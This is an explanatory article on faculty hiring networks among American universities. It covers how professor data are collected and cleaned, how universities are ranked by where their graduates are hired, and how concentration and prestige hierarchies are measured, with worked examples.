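# Faculty Hiring Networks and the Prestige Hierarchy of Universities

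## What a faculty hiring network is and how one is assembled

A faculty hiring network is a map of where professors trained and where they now work. Each university is a point, and each professor is an arrow from the university that granted the doctorate to the university that employs them. Sociologists drew such maps for single disciplines in the early 2000s. Since 2015 researchers have drawn them from nearly complete lists of professors, first in three fields and then across American academia. The maps show that a small share of universities train most professors, and that most professors work at universities ranked below the one where they trained. These patterns are relevant to who gets an academic job and how ideas spread. They also matter to anyone building up a new research field, such as AI safety (research on preventing serious harm from AI systems), who needs to know whose students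 universities will hire.

### From doctorate to professorship

An academic career in the United States normally begins with a doctorate, several years of supervised research that end in a dissertation. About 92.7 percent of tenured and tenure-track professors at American universities that grant PhDs hold a doctorate, according to *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Most of the exceptions are in fields where practice counts for more than research. In theatre departments, for example, two-thirds of professors have no doctorate.

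The path from a PhD to a professorship depends on the field. In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore traced the postdoctoral histories of 27,299 professors and found that 2 percent of those in accounting and 95 percent of those in molecular biology had held at least one postdoc, a temporary research post. Other graduates first work in government, industry or visiting positions, according to *Where are GIScience Faculty Hired from?* (2025), a study of geographic information science. They are seeking a tenure-track post, usually an assistant professorship, which can become permanent after a trial period of some years. People who stay in the field of their doctorate reach their first tenure-track post an average of 5.4 years after the degree.

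Departments generally hire once a year. A committee of professors reads the applicants' papers and reference letters, interviews a few people and discusses their promise. Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, describe a competition that depends on subjective expert evaluation, in which a candidate hired by one department is no longer available to the others. The committee has to predict decades of work from a short record, and it relies partly on the candidate's training. So Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore (2015), in *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks*, treat each hire as an "implicit assessment" in which a department favorably judges the teaching and research at the university that trained the graduate. By accepting the job, the graduate also judges the employer favorably.

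Any single hire is weak evidence of this kind. The person hired may have been the committee's third choice, or may have taken the job to live near family. Over thousands of hires, such accidents should largely cancel out. Averaging does not remove habits that committees share, such as any tendency to defer to famous names. Clauset and colleagues therefore use "prestige" to mean a mixture of scholarly merit and other factors, including social status and geography.

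Suppose the arrows represent four historians employed at three universities, Ashford, Birchwood and Calder. Three earned their doctorates at Ashford; one stayed there, one went to Birchwood and one to Calder. The fourth trained at Birchwood and works at Calder.

| Doctorate from | Works at Ashford | Works at Birchwood | Works at Calder | Professors trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashford | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
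| Birchwood | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Calder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Professors employed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The body of this table contains the whole network. The entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of professors at university *j* who hold doctorates from university *i*, and each such hire is called a placement. Each row sums to a university's faculty production, the number of current professors it trained, and each column sums to the number it employs. The historian who trained at Ashford and now works there is a self-hire, shown by an arrow that loops back to Ashford. Calder employs the most historians here but trained none of them, so a large department does not necessarily train many professors. Ranking methods formalize the kind of order that even these four arrows suggest, with Ashford on top because nobody from Birchwood or Calder works there.

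One real arrow connects the University of New Mexico, where Aaron Clauset earned his doctorate, to the University of Colorado Boulder, where he teaches. His co-author Hunter Wapman gives this example in Lab Manager.

### From interviews to censuses

Sociologists studied academic hiring before anyone mapped it as a network. In 1958 Theodore Caplow and Reece McGee published *The Academic Marketplace*, a book on how major American universities filled their posts. For every professor who left one of nine large universities between July 1954 and July 1956 (Time counted ten universities), they interviewed the department chairman and one other colleague. They concluded that universities look for people whose publications will raise the university's national standing. Jencks, in *Universities 'On the Make' Emphasize Production Line of Scholarly Research*, a review for the Harvard Crimson, illustrated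 the point with a chairman who leaves a Chaucer scholar's articles unread on his desk while he asks friends at the candidate's university whether the young man will be productive. Jencks also objected, fairly, that Caplow and McGee had not talked to anyone who was looking for a job. In their introduction to a later edition of the book (2017), Caplow and McGee still described prestige as the commodity traded in the academic market.

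Ten years after the book first appeared, Merton proposed a mechanism in *The Matthew Effect in Science* that could keep prestige where it already was. He studied how individual scientists receive credit, and drew partly on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates and on scientists' diaries and letters. He argued that well-known scientists receive more recognition than unknown ones for comparable work, and named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more. The general process, in which past success makes further success more likely, is called cumulative advantage. Merton suspected that a similar process, on a larger scale, concentrated scientific resources and talent.

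The network approach began when sociologists started to view departments as partners exchanging PhDs. In *The Academic Caste System*, Burris (2004) used these exchanges among sociology departments to argue that a department's prestige comes from its position in the network, rather than from the quality of its members' and graduates' publications, as was commonly thought. He considered prestige a form of social capital, a resource that consists of connections. *Social Networks in Political Science* (Fowler, Grofman and Masuoka, 2007) examined the placement network in political science. Daniel Larremore noted in an American Physical Society (APS) article that such studies typically used a single year's data and often covered a single field.

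The 2015 study by Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore covered nearly 19,000 professors in 461 departments and schools. The team collected the data by hand, one field after another, between May 2011 and August 2013. *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks* (Lee, Clauset and Larremore, 2021) lists 9,336 of the professors in business, 5,032 in computer science and 4,556 in history. The census that Wapman and colleagues published in 2022 is much larger, covering 295,089 professors at 368 universities from 2011 to 2020. They obtained the raw records from the Academic Analytics Research Center, which tracks university employment, and cleaned them themselves.

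### Choosing the departments

Clauset and colleagues drew 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada from the Forsythe List, a register of PhD-granting computing departments that the Computing Research Association maintained. They added 112 business schools and 144 history departments from similar lists.

A department can span more than one field. *Automatically assembling a full census of an academic field* (Morgan, Way and Clauset, 2018) reports that 46 of those 205 departments also house electrical engineers, whom the collectors had to remove by hand. Wapman and colleagues, who sorted 10,612 departments into 107 fields, instead counted a mixed department in each of its fields, so a Department of Physics and Astronomy counted in both. This put 23 percent of professors in more than one field. They also dropped any department that was missing from the records in half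 or more of the years, which removed 3.4 percent of the professors and 24 of the original 392 universities, most of them seminaries.

Both teams included only institutions that grant doctorates, so colleges that mainly teach undergraduates are absent. Chris Marsicano, a professor at one such college, Davidson, objected to this when the 2022 paper came out. Wapman replied in an email to Higher Ed Dive that the team would have liked to include those colleges but had no data on them. The omission probably biases the network, because a university that sends many of its graduates to teaching colleges appears to produce fewer professors than it does.

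### Listing the professors

Next, someone has to go through each department's web page and decide who counts, usually by job title. For a recent census of American computer science, described in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2025) hired seven undergraduates to list 5,670 professors in 178 departments. The students kept assistant, associate, full and distinguished professors. They skipped lecturers, adjuncts, visitors, retired professors and anyone with "teaching" or "research" before "professor" in their title, since those posts usually lie outside the tenure track. When the team collected 400 of the entries a second time, it found 11 people whose titles should have kept them off the list and 4 with a wrong university. Errors at that rate barely change the overall pattern, though one misplaced arrow could matter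 for a university that has only three.

Hand collection is slow. The 2011 list of computer scientists took 13 people about 1,600 hours and cost $16,000. Morgan and colleagues wrote a program to replace most of that work:

1. The program starts at a department's homepage and follows links that contain words such as "faculty" or "people" until it reaches the staff directory.
2. It works out how the page's code separates one person from the next.
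3. It extracts names, titles, email addresses and personal web pages.
4. It deletes everyone whose title falls outside the tenure track.

The program took about three hours of processor time on an ordinary laptop to cover all 205 departments, and it found 5,237 professors in 2017. A hand check of 69 directories showed that it had found 1,868 of the 1,872 people it should have found and wrongly included 12 others. The directories gave no clear title for 509 professors, so Morgan and colleagues paid online workers to look up their titles. When run on other fields without adjustment, the program found the first person on the page for 82 percent of history departments and 77 percent of business schools.

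For a hiring network, the program's more serious shortcoming is that it does not record where people earned their doctorates. It identifies the employing university, where each arrow ends, but the doctoral university, where the arrow starts, has to be looked up. Language models may now do part of this search. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore used one with web search to find the postdoctoral histories for their study.

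A list of professors, whether compiled by a person or a program, leaves out graduates who did not become professors. Suppose one university grants 500 doctorates in a field and 50 of those graduates become professors, while another grants 60 and 40 become professors. The network would show the first university's higher production, but not that graduates of the second were far more likely to become professors. Headworth and Freese (2015), in *Credential Privilege or Cumulative Advantage?*, avoided this problem by starting with everyone who earned an American sociology doctorate over a five-year period and then looking at who got a research-oriented tenure-track job.

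Graduates who work for companies, government agencies or independent institutes are missing too. Where a large part of a field's research happens in such places, a faculty network describes only the university side. The list is also a poor guide to the current job market, because it combines decades of hiring. The computer scientists whose first appointments Way and colleagues could date had started between 1970 and 2011, and the list excludes people who had quit or retired before the count.

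### Finding where each professor trained

Researchers usually find the doctoral university and the year of the degree on a résumé or a personal homepage. The year lets them tell recent hires from older ones. Wapman and colleagues, for instance, count a professor as new if their first recorded faculty post came within four years of the degree.

Their records gave the university of each doctorate but not the department. An arrow in the computer science network may therefore start in a mathematics department, and some self-hires only moved between departments of the same university. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore have since identified the doctoral departments of 107,039 professors by matching dissertation records, researcher profiles and the affiliations on published papers. They found that 37 percent of these professors work in a different field from the one they trained in. In computer science,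 the share is 28 percent. The number of computer science professors a university produces is therefore a rough measure of its computer science department's output, and an even rougher measure of a single research group's. However, the mismatch is partly a matter of labels, since 77.5 percent of the people who changed fields kept the same research topic.

### Cleaning the records

The same university can appear under several names. One professor reports a doctorate from the University of Oxford and another from Keble College, which is part of Oxford. Unless someone merges the two names, Oxford is recorded as two smaller producers of doctorates. Wapman and colleagues merged such names by hand. When they could not identify an institution, such as "Medical University, England," they discarded the degree but kept the person in the dataset.

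People can also appear twice, often because a department still lists a former member on its website. To find these duplicates, the students working for Barnes and colleagues searched for every name with and without its middle initial. If they found someone at two universities, they checked for a personal page or résumé that showed the current job. When a professor has actually moved, researchers must choose which employer the arrow points to. In the census for 2011 to 2020, 6.9 percent of professors changed university at least once. Wapman and colleagues used the latest employer, then repeated the analysis with the first. The share of professors working at a university more prestigious than the one that trained them did not change significantly in any field, and it differed by only 0.7 percent for academia as a whole.

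Joint appointments raise a similar question inside one university, since a biologist may be on the rosters of both a biology department and a medical school. Wapman and colleagues kept only the primary appointment in their field-level networks. They identified it with two rules. If a professor held only one of the posts in some year, that post is primary. If a promotion appears on only one roster, the department with the outdated roster is secondary. The rules did not identify a primary appointment for 1.2 percent of professors.

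Foreign doctorates are harder to handle, because the universities that granted them are outside the sample. In the 2015 data, 86 percent of professors had trained at one of the sampled institutions. The version in Netzschleuder's *faculty_hiring* (2021), an entry in an online catalog of network data, groups the rest into one extra point called "All others." In the later census, 11 percent of professors held doctorates from outside the United States, ranging from 2 percent in education to 19 percent in the natural sciences. Wapman and colleagues counted these people as professors but left them out when measuring production and prestige. The census does not cover Oxford's own professors, for example, so the network could show Oxford graduates hired by American universities but no one hired by Oxford, which would then seem to export graduates without hiring any. With Oxford left out, the network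 cannot be used to compare it with Stanford as a source of professors.

As a last step before ranking a field's network, Wapman and colleagues removed every university that did not employ at least one professor trained at a university in the network. Removing one university could cause another to fail this test, so they repeated it until all the remaining universities passed. The resulting network for academia as a whole has 238,281 arrows, one for each professor.

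## Ranking universities by where their graduates are hired

A hiring network shows who hired whose graduates, but it doesn't rank universities. To rank them, Wapman and colleagues define a department as prestigious if other prestigious departments hire its graduates. Counting each university's placements would be simpler, but it would mostly reward size. It would also tie two universities that had each trained 40 professors, even if one's graduates work at Berkeley and Stanford and the other's work in departments that place almost none of their own graduates as professors.

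This definition is circular, since working out one department's prestige requires knowing the prestige of others. Chess ratings have the same problem, because a win counts for more against a strong opponent, whose strength depends on their own wins. The solution is to calculate all the ratings together. Minimum violation ranking and SpringRank search for the set of ranks that best fits all the hires. PageRank instead starts every university with the same score, then repeatedly recomputes each university's score from the scores of those that hire its graduates, until the scores stop changing.

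A network of ten professors and three universities is small enough to rank by hand:

| Doctorate from | Works at A | Works at B | Works at C | Professors trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Professors employed | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

### Minimum violation ranking

A placement is upward if the graduate works at a university that ranks above the one that trained them. Minimum violation ranking counts each upward placement as a violation and looks for the order with the fewest. Three universities can stand in six orders:

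| Order, from the top | Upward placements |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 |
| A, C, B | 3 |
| B, A, C | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 |
| B, C, A | 7 |
| C, B, A | 9 |

The best order is A, B, C. It has one violation, a graduate of B who works at A, so 1 placement in 10 is upward.

Sometimes several orders tie for the fewest violations. If B had placed nobody at C, for example, the orders A, B, C and A, C, B would each have one violation. Way and colleagues therefore define a university's rank as its average position across all the tied orders, so B and C would both have a rank of 2.5. In the resulting ranking of the 205 computer science departments in their study, 12 percent of placements run upward. The ranking also agrees fairly closely with the U.S. News & World Report ranking of computer science departments (*r*² = 0.80). That agreement is only mild support for either ranking, because hiring committees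 may have been influenced by the magazine's ranking.

Checking every order is impossible for a real field, since the number of ways to order 205 departments has 387 digits. Finding the order with the fewest violations is equivalent to the feedback arc set problem in computer science, which asks for the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no closed loops in a network. No known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A program might instead start with some order, swap universities, and keep any swap that does not add violations. Such a search can get stuck at an order that no single swap improves, even though a better one exists.

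The method also treats all violations alike. A graduate of the lowest-ranked department who gets a job at the highest-ranked one counts the same as a graduate who moves from second place to first. Because the method produces only an ordering, it does not show how far apart first and second place are.

### SpringRank

De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017), in *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*, proposed a method that gives each university a score on a continuous scale. They picture each hire as a spring that connects the doctoral university to the employer. The spring is at rest when the doctoral university sits exactly one unit above the employer, and at any other distance it stores energy. SpringRank finds the scores that minimize the total energy:

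*H*(*s*) = ½ Σ *A*ᵢⱼ (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − 1)²

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of university *i*, *A*ᵢⱼ is again the number of placements from *i* to *j*, and the sum runs over all pairs of universities. A hire between two universities with equal scores adds ½ to the energy, and a hire one unit up the scale or three units down adds 2. The penalty for long downward moves reflects an assumption that universities tend to hire from others near them in rank, usually from slightly above. As a result, many placements from a top university to the bottom of the scale bring the two ends closer together. A self-hire adds ½ whatever the scores are, so it has no effect on the ranking.

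Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every score would leave all the springs unchanged. One score can therefore be any convenient number. For the three universities, let C's score be 0 and write *a* and *b* for the scores of A and B. The energy is then:

*H* = ½ [4(*a* − *b* − 1)² + 3(*a* − 1)² + 2(*b* − 1)² + (*b* − *a* − 1)²]

At the minimum, the slope of *H* is zero with respect to both *a* and *b*. Taking the two derivatives and collecting terms gives two equations:

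- 8*a* − 5*b* = 6
- −5*a* + 7*b* = −1

Their solution is *a* = 37/31, about 1.19, and *b* = 22/31, about 0.71.

The order is again A, B, C, but now we can also see the gaps. A is 0.48 above B, and B is 0.71 above C. Without the single graduate of B who works at A, the gap between A and B would be 0.77 instead of 0.48.

A real network needs one such equation for each university. These equations are linear, so a computer can solve them in seconds even for networks with millions of points. When De Bacco and colleagues ranked history, business and computer science departments, they found a long tail at the top, so the most prestigious universities are further ahead of the rest than you could tell from a numbered list. Wapman and colleagues ranked their census with SpringRank too, but then converted the scores to percentiles, which make fields easier to compare but discard the gaps between scores.

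No true ranking exists to check these scores against, so De Bacco and colleagues tested whether the scores could predict hires. They hid a fifth of the arrows, ranked the universities using the rest, and estimated the probability that each hidden arrow pointed in a given direction. They then did the same with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from wins and losses. SpringRank was at least as accurate in every trial for computer science, in 98 percent of trials for history and in 67 percent for business. On a second measure, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, Bradley-Terry did better in most of the business trials.

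### PageRank

Google's founders developed PageRank to order web pages. It counts a link for more if the link comes from a page that itself ranks highly. To use it for prestige, one has to reverse the arrows of the hiring network so that they run from the employer to the doctoral university, since it is the employer that makes the favorable judgment. The calculation has four steps:

1. Every university starts with an equal score, here one third.
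2. Each university's score is divided among the universities that trained its professors, in proportion to their numbers. Three fifths of C's score goes to A and two fifths to B. All of B's score goes to A, and all of A's goes to B.
3. Each new score is a mixture of what the university received and a small equal share for everyone. The usual proportions are 85 and 15 percent.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the scores stop changing.

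The final scores are 0.477 for A, 0.473 for B and 0.050 for C. A and B almost tie, even though A placed four graduates at B and B placed only one at A. This is because A employs only one professor, so its whole score goes to B through that single hire. The equal share in step 3 is also necessary here, because without it C's score would fall to zero and A and B would exchange scores forever. Forgetting to reverse the arrows would put C first, because PageRank would then give universities higher scores for hiring from the others.

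De Bacco and colleagues point out another drawback of PageRank and similar methods. These methods give high scores to a few universities and reveal little about the order of the rest.

Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, applied PageRank to 12,207 moves by professors between American universities from 2011 to 2020. The arrows in their network already point in the right direction for PageRank, towards the university that gains the professor. Across 354 universities, the resulting ranking has a correlation of 0.75 with a PageRank ranking based on hiring. This is some evidence that hiring rankings capture more than the size of doctoral programs, because a mid-career move is a separate decision from a first appointment. The check is not fully independent, though, because Yan and Ni used employment records from the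 same center that supplied the census of Wapman and colleagues.

### Testing whether a hierarchy is steeper than chance

Researchers measure the steepness of a hierarchy by the share of placements that run upward, with a smaller share indicating a steeper hierarchy. But a ranking method will produce an order from almost any data, including random data, and the order it produces makes upward placements look rare. For example, De Bacco and colleagues found that minimum violation ranking gave an appealing order of dominance among Asian elephants, with only a few violations. Their statistical test found no significant hierarchy, however, and they concluded that the order "may well be illusory."

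Differences in faculty production can also create a hierarchy without any preference for prestige. A university that trains hundreds of professors and employs twenty will rank high even if every department picks its professors by lottery from the same pool of graduates. To find out whether a real hierarchy is steeper than this, Wapman and colleagues compared each network with a null model, a randomized version of the same network:

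1. They ranked the real network with SpringRank and calculated the share of placements that run upward.
2. They set self-hires aside and rewired the other placements at random, while keeping the number of professors that each university hired and the number that it placed. One way to do this is to pick two hires and swap their employers, many times over.
3. They ranked the rewired network from scratch and calculated its share of upward placements, with self-hires still in the total.
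4. They repeated this for 1,000 rewired networks and checked how often chance produced a hierarchy as steep as the real one.

Ranking each rewired network from scratch is essential because it gives the random data the same opportunity to look orderly as the real data. Setting self-hires aside also matters, because universities hire their own graduates far more often than chance would predict. Rewiring those hires would turn many of them into placements between universities, so the random networks would contain more placements that could run up or down the ranking than the real network does.

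This test can't detect anything for A, B and C, because every rewired network is identical to the original. Without self-hires, A's only job has to go to a graduate of B, because C has no graduates. B's four jobs then have to go to graduates of A, and the remaining five graduates work at C. So the numbers of graduates that each university hires and places are enough to produce what may look like a steep hierarchy, with only 1 upward placement in 10.

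Wapman and colleagues found significantly steeper hierarchies than in the rewired networks in 94 of 107 fields, in all eight broader domains, and in academia as a whole. In the other 13 fields, the number of people each university hired and placed could account for the steepness. No field's hierarchy was significantly less steep than expected by chance, but pharmacy, immunology and pathology came closest. In pharmacy, the real hierarchy was less steep than most of the random ones. Pathology's ranking also has the weakest correlation with the rankings of other fields, 0.2 on average, while nearly half of all pairs of fields have a correlation above 0.7. Both results suggest that a department's rank in pathology means less than its rank in most fields.

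Passing the test means that the size of departments and the number of professors they train cannot explain the whole hierarchy, but the test does not identify what explains the rest. The rewired networks do not account for distance or research specialty, for example, and either could influence who hires from whom. The test may also understate the role of prestige. If prestige helps a university train many professors, the rewired networks already include that part of its influence.

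The choice of null model makes a large difference. De Bacco and colleagues kept the number of hires between each pair of universities and randomized only their direction. All three hiring networks they studied had far lower energy than the randomized versions. This test is easier to pass, however, because randomizing the directions also removes the inequality in production. Yan and Ni used the stricter kind of null model for moves between universities. They divided universities into five tiers and found that the share of moves to a higher tier exceeded the share to a lower tier by 15.2 percentage points. In the randomized networks, the difference was 11.1 points, so most of the imbalance came from how many professors each university gained and lost overall.

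Comparing steepness between papers also requires checking how each one defines it. Lee and colleagues define ρ as the share of placements that run upward, which would make ρ zero in a perfect hierarchy. But they also write that a larger ρ means a network is closer to a perfect hierarchy, which would be true only if ρ were the share that does not run upward. For A, B and C, ρ is 0.1 by their definition but would have to be 0.9 to fit their interpretation.

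### Sparse data

A ranking is least reliable when it is based on few hires. Del Castillo, Meyers and Chen (2018), in *A Social Network Analysis of the ORIE faculty hiring Network*, mapped 1,179 professors in 83 departments of industrial engineering and operations research. These departments had 14.2 professors on average, compared with 21.4 in computer science and 70.1 in business schools. Akbari, Escobedo and Sefair (2026), in *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem*, reanalyzed the same data and noted that only 5 percent of the possible directed links between departments exist. Most pairs of departments have never hired from each other, so their relative order depends on chains of hires through other departments.

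In later work, Del Castillo and colleagues tested how much the ranking depended on individual hires. They created 1,000 variations of the network by drawing hires at random, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They then ranked each variation by minimum violations and ordered the departments by their average rank. Akbari and colleagues applied the same criterion once, to the original network. The results for some departments differ widely:

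| Department | Original network | Average over 1,000 variations |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | 2nd | 1st |
| Stanford University | 3rd | 2nd |
| University of Texas at Austin | 6th | 16th |
| University of Miami | 49th | 68th |
| Northeastern University | 56th | 82nd |

Both columns use the same criterion, so the differences must come from the resampling and from the choice among equally good orderings. The top of the ranking was much more stable, with Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Cornell in the first seven places both times.

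The choice of penalty also affects positions further down the ranking. When Del Castillo and colleagues penalized violations more heavily the further up the graduate moved, Washington University in St. Louis fell from 43rd to 66th place and Case Western rose from 53rd to 32nd. Such numbers are a poor basis for choosing between two mid-ranked departments in a small field.

### Near-ties

Most ranking methods give every university its own place, even when the data can't distinguish it from its neighbors. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025), in *Learning when to rank*, developed a method that lets universities share a rank unless there is enough evidence to separate them. It begins with each university in its own group, ordered by the Bradley-Terry model, and merges neighboring groups one pair at a time until only one group remains. It then selects whichever of these groupings is most probable given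 the data. The calculation favors fewer groups, so the method keeps an extra rank only if it explains the hires noticeably better.

When Morel-Balbi and Kirkley applied this method to computer science hiring in the United States, they found a small elite group of departments at the top whose ranks did not differ meaningfully. The groups were well separated, with very little upward movement between them. The data for this field are therefore better evidence that a department belongs to the leading group than that it ranks third rather than fifth.

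The method has limits. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley also created artificial data in which 50 players belonged to three levels of skill. With few matches, the method put all the players in one group, a cautious result, whereas Bradley-Terry still produced a complete ranking. With many matches and small differences in skill, the method recovered the three levels, but the statistical comparison between the two models favored Bradley-Terry, which gave each player a separate rank.

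SpringRank offers another way to deal with near-ties, because De Bacco and colleagues show how to calculate the uncertainty of each score and how the errors in different scores are related. A list of percentiles omits this information, so a reader cannot tell which neighboring universities are really distinct.

### Mutual hiring at the top

Strict rankings also represent mutual hiring poorly. In industrial engineering, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Cornell hire many of each other's graduates. Minimum violation ranking has to place one university in each pair above the other and count the hires in one direction as violations, even if the numbers in the two directions are almost equal.

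Akbari and colleagues changed the rules to let a group of departments tie if each has hired at least one graduate of every other department in the group. Hires within a tied group no longer count as upward placements, and the algorithm looks for the order, with or without ties, that leaves the fewest upward placements. In industrial engineering, this puts Carnegie Mellon first and Berkeley second, with MIT and Stanford tied for third and Cornell and Princeton tied for fifth.

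A tie under these rules is weaker evidence of equal prestige than a near-tie in SpringRank, where the number of hires in each direction affects the scores. The tie shows that hiring ran in both directions. In the ten-professor example, A and B would tie for first place because each has hired from the other and a tie removes the only violation, even though A placed four graduates at B and hired one from B. Akbari and colleagues recommend their method for cases where mutual hiring is fairly balanced, but the rules do not require this balance.

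Self-hires have no effect on this ranking either, which Akbari and colleagues consider a limitation. They argue that a department near the top has few higher-ranked places to recruit from, so hiring its own graduates may reflect prestige. MIT and Stanford do have the most self-hires in the field, with 20 and 10 respectively. But self-hires are also common in low-ranked departments. When Akbari and colleagues divided the departments into three tiers, the bottom tier had 50 self-hires, the same number as the much smaller top tier.

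The published list also contains a different kind of tie, marked with an asterisk. These ties are between departments next to each other in the ranking that have not hired each other's graduates and could trade places without changing the number of violations. Ten departments tie this way for 74th place, the lowest in the ranking. There are too few hires to put them in order, so the tie does not show that they are equally prestigious.

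## Measuring how few universities train most professors

A ranking does not measure how much universities differ in the number of professors they train. In the ten-professor network, A trained 7 professors, B trained 3 and C trained none. Researchers summarize the inequality in such counts with the Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income and wealth.

### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

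A Lorenz curve starts with the university that trained the fewest professors, adds the others in ascending order and plots the running total:

| Universities included | Share of universities | Share of professors trained |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.33 | 0 |
| C and B | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| C, B and A | 1 | 1 |

If all three universities had trained equal numbers, the curve would be a straight diagonal, because a third of them would have trained a third of the professors. The real curve lies below that line. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by 0.5, the area under the diagonal.

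The area under the curve divides into three vertical strips, each a third wide. Their average heights are 0, 0.15 and 0.65, so the area is (0 + 0.15 + 0.65) / 3, or about 0.267. The Gini coefficient is then (0.5 − 0.267) / 0.5, or about 0.47.

Comparing the universities in pairs gives the same answer:

*G* = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*m*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of professors that university *i* trained, *n* is the number of universities and *m* is the average number trained per university. The three pairs of universities differ by 4, 7 and 3. The sum counts each pair twice, so it equals 28. The denominator is 2 × 9 × 10/3 = 60, and 28/60 is again 0.47.

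The coefficient depends heavily on which universities are on the list. Dropping C, which trained nobody, would lower it from 0.47 to 0.20, even though A and B would have trained just as many professors. Its maximum for *n* universities is 1 − 1/*n*, so it can't exceed 0.67 for three universities, even if one trains everybody, while for several hundred the maximum is almost 1.

### Concentration in the United States

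Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore found in 2015 that a quarter of the institutions in their sample had trained between 71 and 86 percent of the professors, depending on the field. Half of the professors came from 18 of 205 departments in computer science and from 8 of 144 in history.

The later census shows similar concentration across American academia. Wapman and colleagues found that 80 percent of its 238,676 professors with American doctorates had trained at 79 of 387 universities, or 20.4 percent. Eight of those 79 trained a fifth of the professors, about as many as the 308 universities outside the group. Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin-Madison and Stanford alone trained 13.8 percent. These five trained more of America's professors than all foreign universities combined.

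The Gini coefficient for academia as a whole is 0.75. The average university on the list trained about 617 of these professors, so a coefficient of 0.75 means that two universities picked at random differ by about 925 professors on average. An article from the APS compared this inequality to the distribution of wealth in the world's most unequal countries. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't establish how evenly universities ought to train professors, since some have far larger doctoral programs than others.

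The coefficient for broad domains ranges from 0.67 in education and in medicine and health to 0.77 in the humanities. Single fields are usually more equal than the domain they belong to. Engineering, for example, has a coefficient of 0.73, but its ten fields range from 0.58 to 0.68. Wapman and colleagues attribute this to the same universities producing many professors across related fields. If different universities led in different fields, their totals would be more equal. A broader category also includes more universities that train few professors, which raises the coefficient, just as including C did.

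There is good evidence that department size does not fully explain the concentration. Universities that employ more professors do tend to place more graduates elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.76. But if size were the whole explanation, the number of professors that departments employ and the number they train would be distributed in the same way, and the two distributions differed significantly in 91 of 107 fields. The census does not count the doctorates that each university granted, so the size of doctoral programs cannot be ruled out as an explanation.

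### How few placements run upward

A hierarchy can be steep without being concentrated. If each university in a chain hired only from the one just above it, and all departments were the same size, every university except the last would train the same number of professors, yet no graduate would move up.

Between 5 and 23 percent of professors in American academia, depending on the field, work at a university more prestigious than the one where they trained. The share is 12 percent in the humanities, 13 percent in mathematics and computing, and 21 percent in medicine and health. For the three fields in the 2015 study, Inside Higher Ed reported a range of about 9 to 14 percent.

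Clauset compared those figures with 50 percent, the share he would expect in a meritocracy. That benchmark is too simple, because upward placements would be less common than downward ones even if the only cause were that some universities train more professors than others. The rewired networks account for this, and most fields still have steeper hierarchies than those networks do.

Some of the professors who don't move up work at the university where they trained. These self-hires make up about 11 percent of professors with American doctorates. Among all professors, the rate ranges from 4.5 percent in the humanities to 16.7 percent in medicine and health. Taking everyone together, the typical professor works at a university that is 18 percent of the hierarchy below the one where they trained. Among those who move down, the typical drop ranges from 28 percent of the hierarchy in electrical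 engineering to 46 percent in classics. Among the few who move up, the typical climb ranges from 6 percent in economics to 26 percent in agronomy.

Jobs at top universities are also scarce. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) covers 32,977 professors whom American universities hired between 2005 and 2018. Only 13 percent of them got a job at a university in the top tenth of their subfield.

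Wapman and colleagues describe the result as a core and periphery. Universities in the core exchange graduates with one another and send many to the periphery, but hire few from it. Much of the core is the same from field to field. Berkeley, Harvard, Stanford, Wisconsin-Madison and Columbia hold 248 of the 1,070 top-ten places across all 107 fields, while 252 universities have no top-ten department.

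The boundary of the core is less certain. *Core–periphery structure in directed networks* compared several detection methods on the 2011–2012 computer science data. Only some found a structure that was significant under both null models, and those methods differed in how strong a structure they found. It is therefore safer to say that computer science has a core than to list its exact members.

Ermagun and Erinne (2022), in *A systematic exclusion induced by institutional ranking in engineering faculty hiring*, looked up where 5,356 professors of chemical, civil, electrical and mechanical engineering had trained, and compared the top 20 institutions in the U.S. News ranking with those ranked 81st to 100th. On average, the top 20 had hired 74 percent of their professors from within the top 20, while the lower group had hired 39 percent from the top 20. The gap was widest in electrical engineering,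 at 78 and 29 percent. Because the ranking comes from a magazine, the pattern cannot be a product of ranking universities by their hiring. Rank does not fully determine whom a program hires, however, since Rochester Institute of Technology, in the lower group for chemical engineering, had hired 71 percent of its professors from the top 20, a larger share than six of the top 20 had.

### Departures after hiring

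Concentration increases after people are hired. Wapman and colleagues calculated separate Gini coefficients for newly hired and established professors, and found more inequality among the established professors in every field.

One possible reason is that universities used to hire from a narrower group than they do now. In that case, the overall coefficient should have fallen between 2011 and 2020 as new professors replaced retiring ones, but it stayed stable. The remaining possibility is that professors from universities that train few professors leave sooner. Wapman and colleagues tested this by estimating how a professor's chance of leaving in a given year depends on where they trained. Professors from these universities were nearly twice as likely to leave. The difference was significant for academia as a whole, for all eight domains and for 49 of the 107 fields.

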